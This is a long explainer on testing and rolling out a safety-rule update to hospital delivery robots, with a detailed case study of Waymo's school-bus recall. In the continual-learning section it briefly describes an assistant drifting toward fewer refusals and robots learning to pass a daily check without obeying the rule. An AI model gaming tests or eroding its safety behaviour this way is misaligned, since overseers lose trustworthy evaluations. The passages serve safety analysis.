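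But the rule compares observed success rates without accounting for chance. If the old rate is 80%, a candidate whose true rate is 65% passes the task check in 25 attempts about 31% of the time. A candidate whose true rate is still 80% fails it about 11% of the time. The skill check can use as few as five calls, and with five, a skill whose true success rate has dropped from 90% to 60% would pass about a third of the time. A skill with fewer than five calls cannot block the update. That is the wrong default for a hospital, because the skills robots rarely use may include the ones for emergencies.

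ROBO-COP ended with an updated policy on six tasks. On three of them, despite the average gain, it succeeded less often than the system that never retrained: 72% against 90%, 86% against 92%, and 76% against 90%, with 50 trials each. The two systems' memories had also diverged, so the new policies may not fully explain the losses. On a real robot, successes rose from 7 to 14 out of 20 with one adopted update, but this is borderline evidence of improvement, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.056 if the trials were independent.

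### Simulators and real corridors

Staging 299 red-light visits on a working ward would take weeks, so most suppliers will want to do part of the testing in simulation. A physics simulator calculates how objects move and collide. It can repeat a scene exactly, put a simulated patient in front of the robot thousands of times without danger, and record every violation automatically. It is good at finding late stops, bad routes and conflicts between rules, but less reliable for problems caused by contact, such as a wheel catching on a door strip, or by glare or dirt on a lens.

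A learned video simulator, often called a world model, is a network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions. Its images can look more like the real ward, which helps in testing whether the policy recognises the lamp. But the video may show a lamp changing colour for no reason, or a robot stopping faster than its brakes allow. A person also has to check the generated video for violations, because Tabbara and colleagues found that vision-language models miss many of them.

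Published comparisons suggest that simulators rank versions more reliably than they measure how badly each one performs. In Zhu, Zhao and colleagues' tests without a written safety policy, GPT-6.1 Sol was more harmful than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both in simulation and on a real arm, but only the real-arm tests revealed how often the models would refuse to start near a person's hand. Römer and colleagues' barrier filter lowered the success rate by 66 percentage points in simulation and only 34 on a real arm, though the tasks were different.

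Researchers often measure how well a simulator matches reality by correlating simulated and real success rates across several policies. A high correlation helps a supplier choose between versions, but a simulator can rank every version correctly and still never reproduce a particular cause of failure, such as a reflection that hides a lamp from the robot. To test a safety rule, the supplier should therefore recreate known real failures in the simulator and count how many reappear. If only 12 of 20 do, simulated runs without failures don't show whether the updated robot avoids the other eight.

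*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ranks several policies using real trials and limits the chance of any mistake in the ranking. It compares the policies in pairs, so five candidate updates make ten comparisons. A simulator, a video model or an engineer's hunch can provide an initial guess about which pairs will be easy to separate. The method uses that guess to divide the permitted risk of error among the pairs, which influences which policies it tests next. In the researchers' experiments, it needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other rigorous methods. A bad guess makes the testing slower but doesn't make a wrong ranking more likely, as long as the engineers settle on the guess before the real trials begin and don't change it afterward.

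The hospital could similarly use simulation to find the most dangerous situations and then test those in the real corridor. Three thousand simulated runs without a violation would support the claim that the violation rate in the simulator is below 0.1%, but they would not replace the 299 real runs.

### What partial credit hides

Partial credit shows that a skill is getting worse before the robot fails completely. After plain fine-tuning on five two-armed tasks, one after another, Zhu, Hong and colleagues' robot scored 43.3 out of 100 for putting fruit in a basket and 50.0 for folding a T-shirt. Pass/fail scoring could have given it zero for both, hiding the fact that it still did about half of the work.

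The same scoring can make a broken rule look minor. In the fruit task, the robot must pick up the dragon fruit, then the banana, then the persimmon. Each fruit earns two points, and a robot that picks up the persimmon before the banana loses one of the six points. A robot that breaks this rule every time can still score 83.3 out of 100. That is reasonable for fruit. But if a Ward 4 delivery were scored in five equal steps, one of which was waiting at the red light, a robot that always ignored the light would still score 80 on red-light trips, and more on average, since most trips have no red light.

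Compliance with the new safety rules therefore needs its own pass/fail score, which good driving cannot offset. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes RoboEval, a benchmark whose separate measures of coordination, safety and stability distinguished policies with similar success rates. Liu and colleagues point out that a forgetting score can also mislead, because a policy that was always poor has little performance to lose. The engineers should report the success rate before and after the update, as well as the difference.

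The infection-control team should also decide what counts as a violation, such as front wheels 20 centimetres past the line, before anyone sees the results.

### A release decision

Suppose the hospital and its supplier agree on the limits below and then test the new version on real robots. The figures are invented, and "worst case" means the 95% confidence limit.

| Group | Limit set in advance | Result | Worst case | Verdict |
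|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies | Under 1% violations | 0 in 120 | 2.5% | Not yet shown |
| The rule nearly applies | Under 5% needless stops | 1 in 100 | 4.7% | Pass |
| An exception holds | Under 5% refusals | 0 in 60 | 4.9% | Pass |
| Old tasks | Drop of less than 5 points | 226 of 240, old version 228 of 240 | 4.2-point drop | Pass |
| Old rule: give way to beds | Under 1% violations | 0 in 300 | Just under 1% | Pass |

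The bed trials were easy to fit into ordinary deliveries. Each red-light trial included a ten-minute wait in a corridor that staff needed, so the team ran out of time after 120 of them.

These results don't yet show that the robot obeys the new rule. It never broke the rule in the 120 trials that tested it, but 120 clean trials are also compatible with a violation rate of 2.5%, more than twice the limit. A manager could easily miss this and read the results as a success, because the robot behaved correctly in 805 of all 820 trials, or 98.2%.

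*RoboLineage* (2026), a system for keeping records of robot updates, offers four recommendations: deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data. A person has to confirm any deployment or rollback. Here the right choice is to collect more data, and 179 more clean trials would reach the limit. The team should decide now what to do if one of those trials has a violation. A plan that allowed one violation from the start would need 473 trials. Aiming for 299 clean trials and switching to the longer plan only after a violation would raise the chance of approving a robot with a 1% violation rate from 5% to about 7.6%. If the engineers change the robot to fix the cause of a violation, the count restarts at zero because the robot is now a new version.

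The hospital could release the update before the remaining trials are finished by closing Ward 4 to robots on the fleet map. It would first check that every robot obeys the closure, and porters would carry the ward's linen and medicine until the trials end.

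## Releasing the update, watching it and withdrawing it

Now that Ward 4 is closed to robots on the fleet map, the hospital can start installing the new version. Suppose it has 40 robots. Any fault that the tests missed will now appear in front of staff and patients, so the engineers should update a few robots first and make sure they can quickly restore the old version.

### One package with one version number

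The parts of an update work only in the right combination. A robot that receives the new policy but keeps an old action range, for example, will make movements of the wrong size. The engineers should put everything that affects behaviour into one package with one version number: the code, the policy weights, the action range, the controller settings, the planner's instructions, the filter's limits, the rules and the map. If the planner runs on another company's servers, the package can name the model but not contain it, so the hospital needs a contract that forbids that company to replace the model without notice.

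Before sending out the package, the supplier computes a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the package changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. Each robot recomputes the hash and refuses the package if the signature doesn't match. This protects the fleet from damaged downloads and tampering, but not from the supplier's own mistakes, such as signing a package that contains last month's rules.

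Robots should download the package into a spare part of their storage and switch to it later, when they are docked and carrying no load. VDA 5050 already separates sending a zone set from enabling it. Doing the same for the whole package means a lost connection can't leave a robot half updated, and the old version stays on the robot in case the engineers need it.

### Silent running, then a few robots

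In shadow mode, the new version receives the same sensor readings as the old one and works out what it would do, but only the old version controls the motors. If the fleet makes 1,200 trips a day, or 30 per robot, and the two versions disagree about something important on 0.5% of them, the engineers have six cases a day to review. While Ward 4 is closed, almost all of these disagreements will be unwelcome, such as a needless stop at another ward's doors. To test the isolation rule itself, the engineers can run the new version on old recordings of robots approaching Ward 4.

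When the two versions disagree, shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the robot had followed the new one. If the new version would have turned left but the old one drives straight on, the next camera picture comes from the old version's route, so the engineers can't tell whether the new version would have got stuck after turning. Running both versions at once may also slow down the one in control. If it does, it is better to run the new version on the day's recordings overnight on a server.

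Next, the engineers let the new version drive two robots, one with each kind of camera mount. They should compare these two with the other 38 on the same days and similar routes. If they compared them with last month's results instead, they could mistake the effects of a busy week on the wards for a software fault.

Two robots make 840 trips in two weeks, enough to expose most everyday faults, but they are much less likely to expose a rare violation. If Ward 4 has reopened and each robot meets the red light twice a day, the pair will meet it 56 times in two weeks. If the true violation rate is 1%, the chance of seeing a violation in that time is about 43%. Sending these two robots on most of the Ward 4 deliveries would help, but a small release can't replace the trials that come before it.

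If the two robots do well, the hospital can widen the release to 8 robots, then 20, then all 40. It should write down in advance what would stop the release, such as a robot entering against the red light even once.

### Robots that disagree with each other

A robot that was in a repair cupboard during the update will come back with the old version and drive past the red light. Fleet control should check each robot's version when it connects and bar any robot without the isolation rule from entering Ward 4.

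Mixed versions can also cause faults that neither version has alone. Suppose version 11 makes robots entering a narrow doorway give way to robots coming out, and version 12 makes robots coming out give way to those entering. If a version 11 robot wants to go in and a version 12 robot wants to come out, both wait, and if the versions are swapped, both set off. Tests with only one version running would not reveal this, so the engineers should also test old and new robots together.

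Large fleets spend days in this mixed state. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took from 16 to 29 June 2026 to update the cars in one recall, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. An earlier update about school buses took from 5 to 17 November 2025 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). During the June update, Waymo began to resume freeway driving four days before the last cars had the new software. It presumably sent the updated cars first, but a hospital shouldn't rely on a dispatcher to remember to do the same with its robots.

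Remote helpers can also be following outdated rules. In the Atlanta floods of May 2026, a passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that a customer service agent had to reverse her Waymo out of a flooded church car park. Waymo replied that its staff can suggest manoeuvres and give context, but can't drive the cars. Even a suggestion can lead a robot to break a rule, so the helper's screen should show the rules for the robot's location, and the runtime filter should check the helper's commands as it checks the policy's.

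### A rollback can remove the new rule

Suppose robots running version 12 start missing the lift door, and an engineer returns all 40 robots to version 11. They can use the lift again, but they no longer respond to the isolation light. If the package includes the map, the rollback may also restore an old map that shows Ward 4 as open.

Emergency closures should therefore be kept in fleet control, outside the package, so that a rollback can't undo them. The engineers could also prepare a rollback package that combines the old weights with the new rule in the filter. That combination is new, so it needs its own trials at the red light before anyone relies on it.

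A rollback doesn't undo everything. The robot's memory may contain episodes the new version recorded, perhaps in a format the old one can't read, and the helpers will still be working from the new guidance. The engineers should rehearse a rollback on one robot that has used the new version for a week, because a freshly updated robot won't have these problems.

### Closing the road until the fix works

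An interim restriction keeps robots away from a situation they can't yet handle. The hospital can close a zone, keep robots out at certain hours or suspend one type of job, usually much faster than it can retrain a policy. California rules approved on 28 April 2026 let emergency officials have a robotaxi fleet directed to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A hospital could set a similar time limit and test it in a drill, in which a night nurse closes a ward and an engineer times how long the last robot takes to confirm.

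Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, both used interim restrictions in 2026. They own their fleets, so they carried out their "recalls" themselves by changing the software or the operating limits.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Interim restriction | Permanent fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, floods (26E026) | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water without stopping | From 20 April, avoided faster roads when and where floods were likely | Still in development on 6 May |
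| Waymo, freeway construction (26E035) | 3,871 | Entered construction zones at speed | From 19 May, restricted freeway driving | Software, 16 to 29 June |
| Zoox, smoke (26E044) | 105 | Could fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke | In July, stricter measures to avoid fire scenes | Software, 15 July |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | In November, stopped freeway driving | None by 30 November |

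On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted the whole affected fleet the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps.

A month later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Waymo said the roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert, one of the signals the company uses (Quartz, 2026). Waymo then stopped all service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already stopped in San Antonio. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

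A restriction that depends on a warning fails when the warning is late. The hospital would have the same problem if it closed Ward 4 only during planned isolations, since a patient with a suspected infection can arrive at any hour. Closing the ward to robots at all times takes more of the porters' time, but nobody has to predict when such a patient will arrive.

The freeway restriction was simpler, but cars entered construction zones again after Waymo lifted it. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, so Waymo restricted freeway driving again. The June software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative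 to other hazards, and slowed a car that might be inside one.

But cars still entered closed lanes. Citing the November filing, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

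The June update didn't solve the problem, but we can't tell from these counts whether it helped. There were 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in the autumn, and nobody has published how many construction zones the cars passed correctly. Waymo also expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so the cars may have encountered more construction zones in the autumn.

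The incidents in the November count began at least 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. If none happened in between, a two-week watch after the update would have found nothing wrong. The hospital should therefore keep counting violations for months after all 40 robots have the update.

Zoox's recall followed a single event, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, braked hard while steering away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Twenty-five days later, Zoox released new software to all 105 cars. Zoox found no similar event in its records, so a few months without another would be weak evidence that the software works. Staged or simulated smoke would be a better test.

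Conditions for lifting a restriction are easier to agree on before the pressure to lift it builds. In June, Waymo decided for itself when its cars could return to the freeway. In November, the California department required Waymo to show that its corrections work before the cars could return. The hospital could copy the November arrangement by giving the infection-control team, not the robot's supplier, the final say on reopening Ward 4.

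### Tracing a violation to its cause

If a robot enters Ward 4 against the red light, the engineers need to know which part failed. For each visit to the doors, the robot should record:

- its version number and the map and rule set in use
- the lamp reading, its age and any nurse's call
- which line of the rule applied, and the result
- the planner's step and the policy's proposed movement
- what the filter changed, and what went to the motors
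- any message from a remote helper, with the helper's identity.

The building should keep its own record of when the lamp is on, because a robot can't log a light it failed to detect. The building's clock and the robot's must also agree. If they are two seconds apart, a robot that crossed the line just after the lamp came on may appear to have crossed beforehand.

| Records of the violation | Probable cause |
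|---|---|
| Building recorded "on", robot recorded "off" | Perception, or an old reading |
| Robot recorded "on" and no call, rule check returned "enter" | The rule, or an outdated rule set |
| Rule check returned "wait", policy drove on | The policy, and a filter that should have stopped it |
| Helper told the robot to proceed | Human advice |

Two of these causes can combine, as when a helper gives bad advice because the robot's screen wrongly reports that the light is off.

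According to Waymo's filings, the car in the flood case detected the water but responded wrongly, so a better water detector alone would not have helped. For the seven cars in the Bay Area, Waymo blamed "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards "and/or failing to recognize" the construction zone. The first fault, where a car recognises the zone but drives through it to avoid something else, requires a different ranking of hazards, and the second requires better perception.

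The engineers should also log the correct stops. Otherwise they will know how many violations occurred but not the rate, as with the freeway figures. They should also count how often the filter intervenes. A small crop of the camera image showing the lamp is enough to check the reading, so none of this requires continuous video of patients.

### Robots that keep learning at work

So far, the robot on the ward has run the version that the engineers tested. That is no longer true if the robot keeps learning at work. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) discusses this problem in language models. A safety test describes one fixed set of weights, so if the weights keep changing after release, the result gradually stops describing the model that people use.

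This can happen without anyone attacking the model. The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so the assistant learns to refuse less often, including when it should refuse. A delivery robot could change the same way. If staff sometimes leave the red light on by mistake, a helper who sends the robot in anyway will often be right, and the robot may learn that the light rarely matters.

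The piece is an argument and contains no measurements of how quickly a test result goes out of date. It also treats continual learning as fairly distant for the most advanced language models, but it has already begun in robots, as in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment.

The simplest answer is to freeze the weights between releases and test each new version as usual. A hospital that releases once a month gets each improvement a few weeks late, but the delay seems worth it to ensure that its robots run only tested versions.

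A second possibility, which the Oxford piece calls drift bounds, is to let the robot learn but require new tests once it has changed too much. Engineers could measure the change on N fixed scenes:

D = (1/N) × Σ ‖π_now(s_i) − π_tested(s_i)‖

where π_now(s_i) is the current policy's action in scene i and π_tested(s_i) is the tested policy's action. An average is dangerous here. If the robot used to stop in one scene out of 1,000 and now drives on at 1 m/s, D rises by only 0.001 m/s. The red-light scenes need their own limit, based on the largest change in any of them. The scenes should also stay out of the training data, because Chen and colleagues found that a policy can change far more on situations it doesn't rehearse.

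The Oxford piece also proposes separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. A runtime filter does this for rules about distances and zones, as long as the learner can't change the filter. This approach works less well for a rule that exists only in the policy's weights.

Regular re-testing can catch problems that the other measures miss. Each morning, all 40 robots could drive up to a test door with a red lamp. If they share one policy and it now breaks the rule on 10% of visits, 40 independent runs have a 98.5% chance of including at least one violation. At a violation rate of 1%, the chance is 33%, so the daily check is likely to catch a collapse in compliance but may miss a slow decline. The learner must not train on these runs, and the engineers should vary the door and the time. Otherwise the robots may get better at passing the test without getting better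 at obeying the rule at Ward 4. The Oxford piece raises this risk for language models.

### What the law asks when software changes a machine

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It treats a physical or digital change to a machine as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change, and if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for certain new protective measures. An update that the manufacturer planned therefore doesn't normally count. But if the hospital's own engineers retrain the policy and the change meets the definition, the hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified robot, including a new conformity assessment. The regulation also requires a log of safety-software versions that remains available for five years after each upload.

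The EU's AI Act sets separate duties that will apply to a delivery robot only if its AI counts as high-risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU product-safety law. For high-risk systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. This gives suppliers a reason to define the limits of learning in advance.

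The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by its own later update or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning. If a company withholds relevant evidence after a court orders its disclosure, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a manufacturer with missing logs could have to pay damages.

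US recall law covers road vehicles, not hospital robots. A company must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that one exists. Waymo's safety board decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April, and NHTSA (2026) dates the company's report 1 May, five working days later. NHTSA also requires Waymo to amend the report once it has a remedy for the flood problem. A company must report a defect even if it installs a fix quickly. Waymo finished an update about police hand signals on 6 November and still filed a recall for it on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

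Standards add practical detail but are usually voluntary. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has a 2025 edition, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which are closer to a delivery robot. Both deal mainly with safety functions that engineers can specify and check, such as a protective stop. They help much less in deciding whether a retrained policy still gives way to beds, so the supplier has to support that claim with its own trials.

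## How a school-bus rule update fared on Waymo's robotaxis

In November 2025, Waymo installed an update to make its robotaxis wait for stopped school buses. The public record of this update comes from the safety defect reports that US companies must file and from cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas. Less is public about hospital robots, because hospitals rarely publish how their robots behave after an update.

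Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, is extended. Waymo was therefore correcting how its cars followed an existing law, not adding a new rule. It still had to install the correction, test it and monitor the results, as the hospital would with the isolation rule.

### A fault that arrived with an update

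On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's first investigation on 17 October, the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

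Waymo explained in recall report 25E084, filed with NHTSA on 10 December, that its software includes features to stop a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the school bus's lights were still flashing.

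These features were not new, but according to Waymo the fault appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo put that release on most of its cars in mid-September. The first event it knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past the stop arm. By this account the fault was a regression, because the cars could wait for school buses and keep out of their way until the change to the predictions brought those two rules into conflict.

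The delivery robot could fail in a similar way. Suppose it must wait outside Ward 4 and give way to beds, and an update makes it quicker to predict that a parked bed is about to move. The robot calculates that it is blocking the bed and drives into the isolation corridor to make way. Neither rule has changed, and a test of the new predictions alone might even show an improvement. To find the fault, the engineers would have to park a bed near the waiting robot and keep the trial running after the robot stops.

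The August release may not explain every violation. Waymo found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that the earlier rate wasn't zero. Austin's count of violations starts in the first week of classes in August (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*), several weeks before most cars had the release. The district's transport director said that some cars passed buses without stopping first (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), which doesn't fit a fault in which a car begins to yield and then changes course.

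The public records also don't show how much of this behaviour the cars had learned from data. Developers often train networks to predict what other road users will do, but the recall report doesn't describe Waymo's method, and engineers may have written the priority-vehicle features by hand. The case is therefore an example of a regression but not evidence of catastrophic forgetting.

### The fix and the violations after it

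On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. After validating the fix, the company installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks clearing the way for other vehicles above waiting for a school bus. It also includes other, unspecified improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

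Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November to reassure it that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five of them came after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

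The rollout took 13 days and 5 November was only the first, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software, and their violations don't show that the fix had failed. But the district couldn't have known the rollout was incomplete from an assurance that updates were in place. Waymo could have avoided the confusion by telling the district how many cars in Austin had the update and when the rest would get it.

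The district demanded that Waymo stop service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee the cars would obey the law. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's school district also asked Waymo to avoid the school run. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped as requested, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but kept the service running. It said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

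By then Austin had recorded another violation. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, the district said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*. The rollout had ended two weeks earlier, so an unfinished installation can't explain this violation. Waymo's recall report, filed nine days after that violation, lists 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November. Either Waymo had not yet analysed the December violation, or it thought something else had caused it.

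Early in December, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. It later said the work covered various light patterns and conditions. This suggests the cars had trouble recognising the buses' lights, a different problem from the one of priorities that the fix addressed.

Austin recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing its total to 24 (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The December violations are a weak argument against the data collection, because Waymo would have needed time to turn four hours of recordings into a tested release. They are a stronger argument for the pause in service that the district wanted, because keeping the cars off the road while buses were running would have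 prevented nearly all of these violations, whatever their cause. Waymo used similar interim restrictions for floods and freeway construction later in 2026.

### A wrong answer from a remote helper

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, opened its own investigation in January. Its preliminary account of the 12 January violation, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different kind of failure.

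At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

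The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it doesn't explain in its account why the helper answered "No". The picture may have been unclear or out of date, or the helper may simply have made a mistake. The wording may also have contributed, because it combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off.

Better driving software might not have prevented this violation, because the car had already stopped and asked for help. In a hypothetical fleet whose cars ask for help at 1% of stopped buses and whose helpers wrongly answer "No" 2% of the time, the cars would pass one stopped bus in 5,000 even if the software made no mistakes of its own.

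Engineers could reduce that number by improving the cars' recognition of buses, so that they request help less often. They could also program a car to ignore a "No" while its own cameras detect flashing red lights. But when a car requests help because its system can't clearly identify the lights, its cameras can't be relied on to catch a wrong answer. The process for helpers needs work too. For example, helpers could answer separate questions about the bus and its signals, or a rule could require two helpers to agree before a car moves. The drawback is that cars will sometimes wait behind a bus that has already switched off its lights.

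Before this happened, on 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo to describe what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and what criteria determine when a car may proceed. Waymo's remote helpers can only advise the cars, but one word of advice led a car to break the law on East Oltorf Street. The hospital should therefore test its helpers as well as its robots, by sending the helpers staged questions from the Ward 4 doors and counting the wrong answers.

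### Two counts that point in opposite directions

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query can lead to a demand for another recall but is not a finding that the fix failed.

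Austin's figures to mid-January show the opposite. Five of its 24 violations certainly came after the fix, those of 1, 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The five that followed Waymo's letter might also have come after 17 November, although that is unlikely for all of them. At most 10 of the 24 therefore happened after the fix. (The NTSB also mentions a violation on 14 January, which would add one to both numbers if Austin had not already counted it.)

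| | Austin's count | NHTSA's count |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Austin | Not limited to one city |
| Period | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Exact dates not public; the evaluation ran from October 2025 to November 2026 |
| What it includes | Violations caught by bus cameras and confirmed by police | Incidents from any source known to NHTSA |
| Total | 24 | Confidential |
| After 17 November 2025 | 5 to 10 | "A majority" |

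Both counts can be right. NHTSA's request to Waymo also used a broad definition, which included passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm. The published summary of the query lists eight citations from Austin, but the district reported 19 in November 2025, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference.

The difference in time period could matter most. About 13 school weeks passed between the start of term and the end of the rollout, and about 35 more passed before NHTSA opened its query. If NHTSA's data cover that whole time, most violations could have come after the fix even if the number per week had fallen by 60%. NHTSA's statement therefore shows that violations continued, but not whether they became less frequent.

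Austin's count can't settle that either. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have expected about nine in the about six school weeks between the fix and mid-January. If the true number was five, there was still about a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer at the old rate. If it was closer to ten, the rate hadn't fallen.

Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. In November it said its cars had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The second claim, if true, is more informative. There were about 19 school weeks from April to early November. If Austin had still been citing one Waymo every two weeks, the chance of no citations in that time would be less than one in 10,000.

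A clean record from April would be good evidence of improvement in Austin, provided the cameras kept recording and the police kept issuing citations. It would be weaker evidence for cities where few buses have cameras. A car can also break the law without getting a citation, as happened in the first event in Waymo's recall report. Waymo may have corrected other causes during the winter, so a clean record would not show that the November fix was adequate. Most incidents could therefore have come after that fix, as NHTSA says, even if the problem has since become much rarer, as Waymo says.

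### Robotaxis and human drivers

Comparing the cars' record over time, or with that of human drivers, requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle, but the answer is not public. Waymo has said only that its cars safely pass through "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

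The figure of "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week is too vague to give a reliable violation rate. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports 20 known violations in Austin and six in Atlanta by 5 December. If all 26 happened in the first 15 weeks of term and "thousands" means 3,000 a week, the cars broke the law in about one encounter in 1,700. But if encounters include every bus that a Waymo meets in traffic, and only a tenth of those buses had stopped with their lights flashing, the rate is about one violation per 170 stopped buses. Both estimates leave out unrecorded violations.

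Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that his department had cited vehicles more than 7,000 times for passing school buses. Waymo received only 24 of those citations. However, about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, while Waymo kept receiving them.

This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because one person meets far fewer stopped buses than a fleet does. Suppose a driver meets one stopped bus a week and has eight weeks of term left after the first citation. If 2% of such drivers get a second citation, they break the law in about 0.25% of encounters. An equally careful fleet that met 500 stopped buses a week would commit about 1.25 violations a week, so it would probably be a repeat offender within a fortnight. The district also sends each citation to the vehicle's registered owner. Waymo owns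 all of these cars, so it receives all of their citations, and a large van-hire company could look just as bad for the same reason.

In its preferred comparison, Waymo says that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That is an important safety record, but it doesn't measure whether a car waits for a school bus, because a car can pass a stopped bus without hitting anyone. Waymo has also claimed that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but it hasn't published the rates behind that claim.

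Five human-driven vehicles also passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo was standing still. The Waymo was doing better than the traffic around it until the helper answered and it passed the bus too.

Even so, the district has a point about Waymo's response to the citations. While a ticket can change only one human driver's behaviour, Waymo can correct every car with one update, so its violations per encounter should fall soon after it learns of a fault. If Waymo published its monthly violation rates per encounter since August 2025, anyone could check whether they fell.
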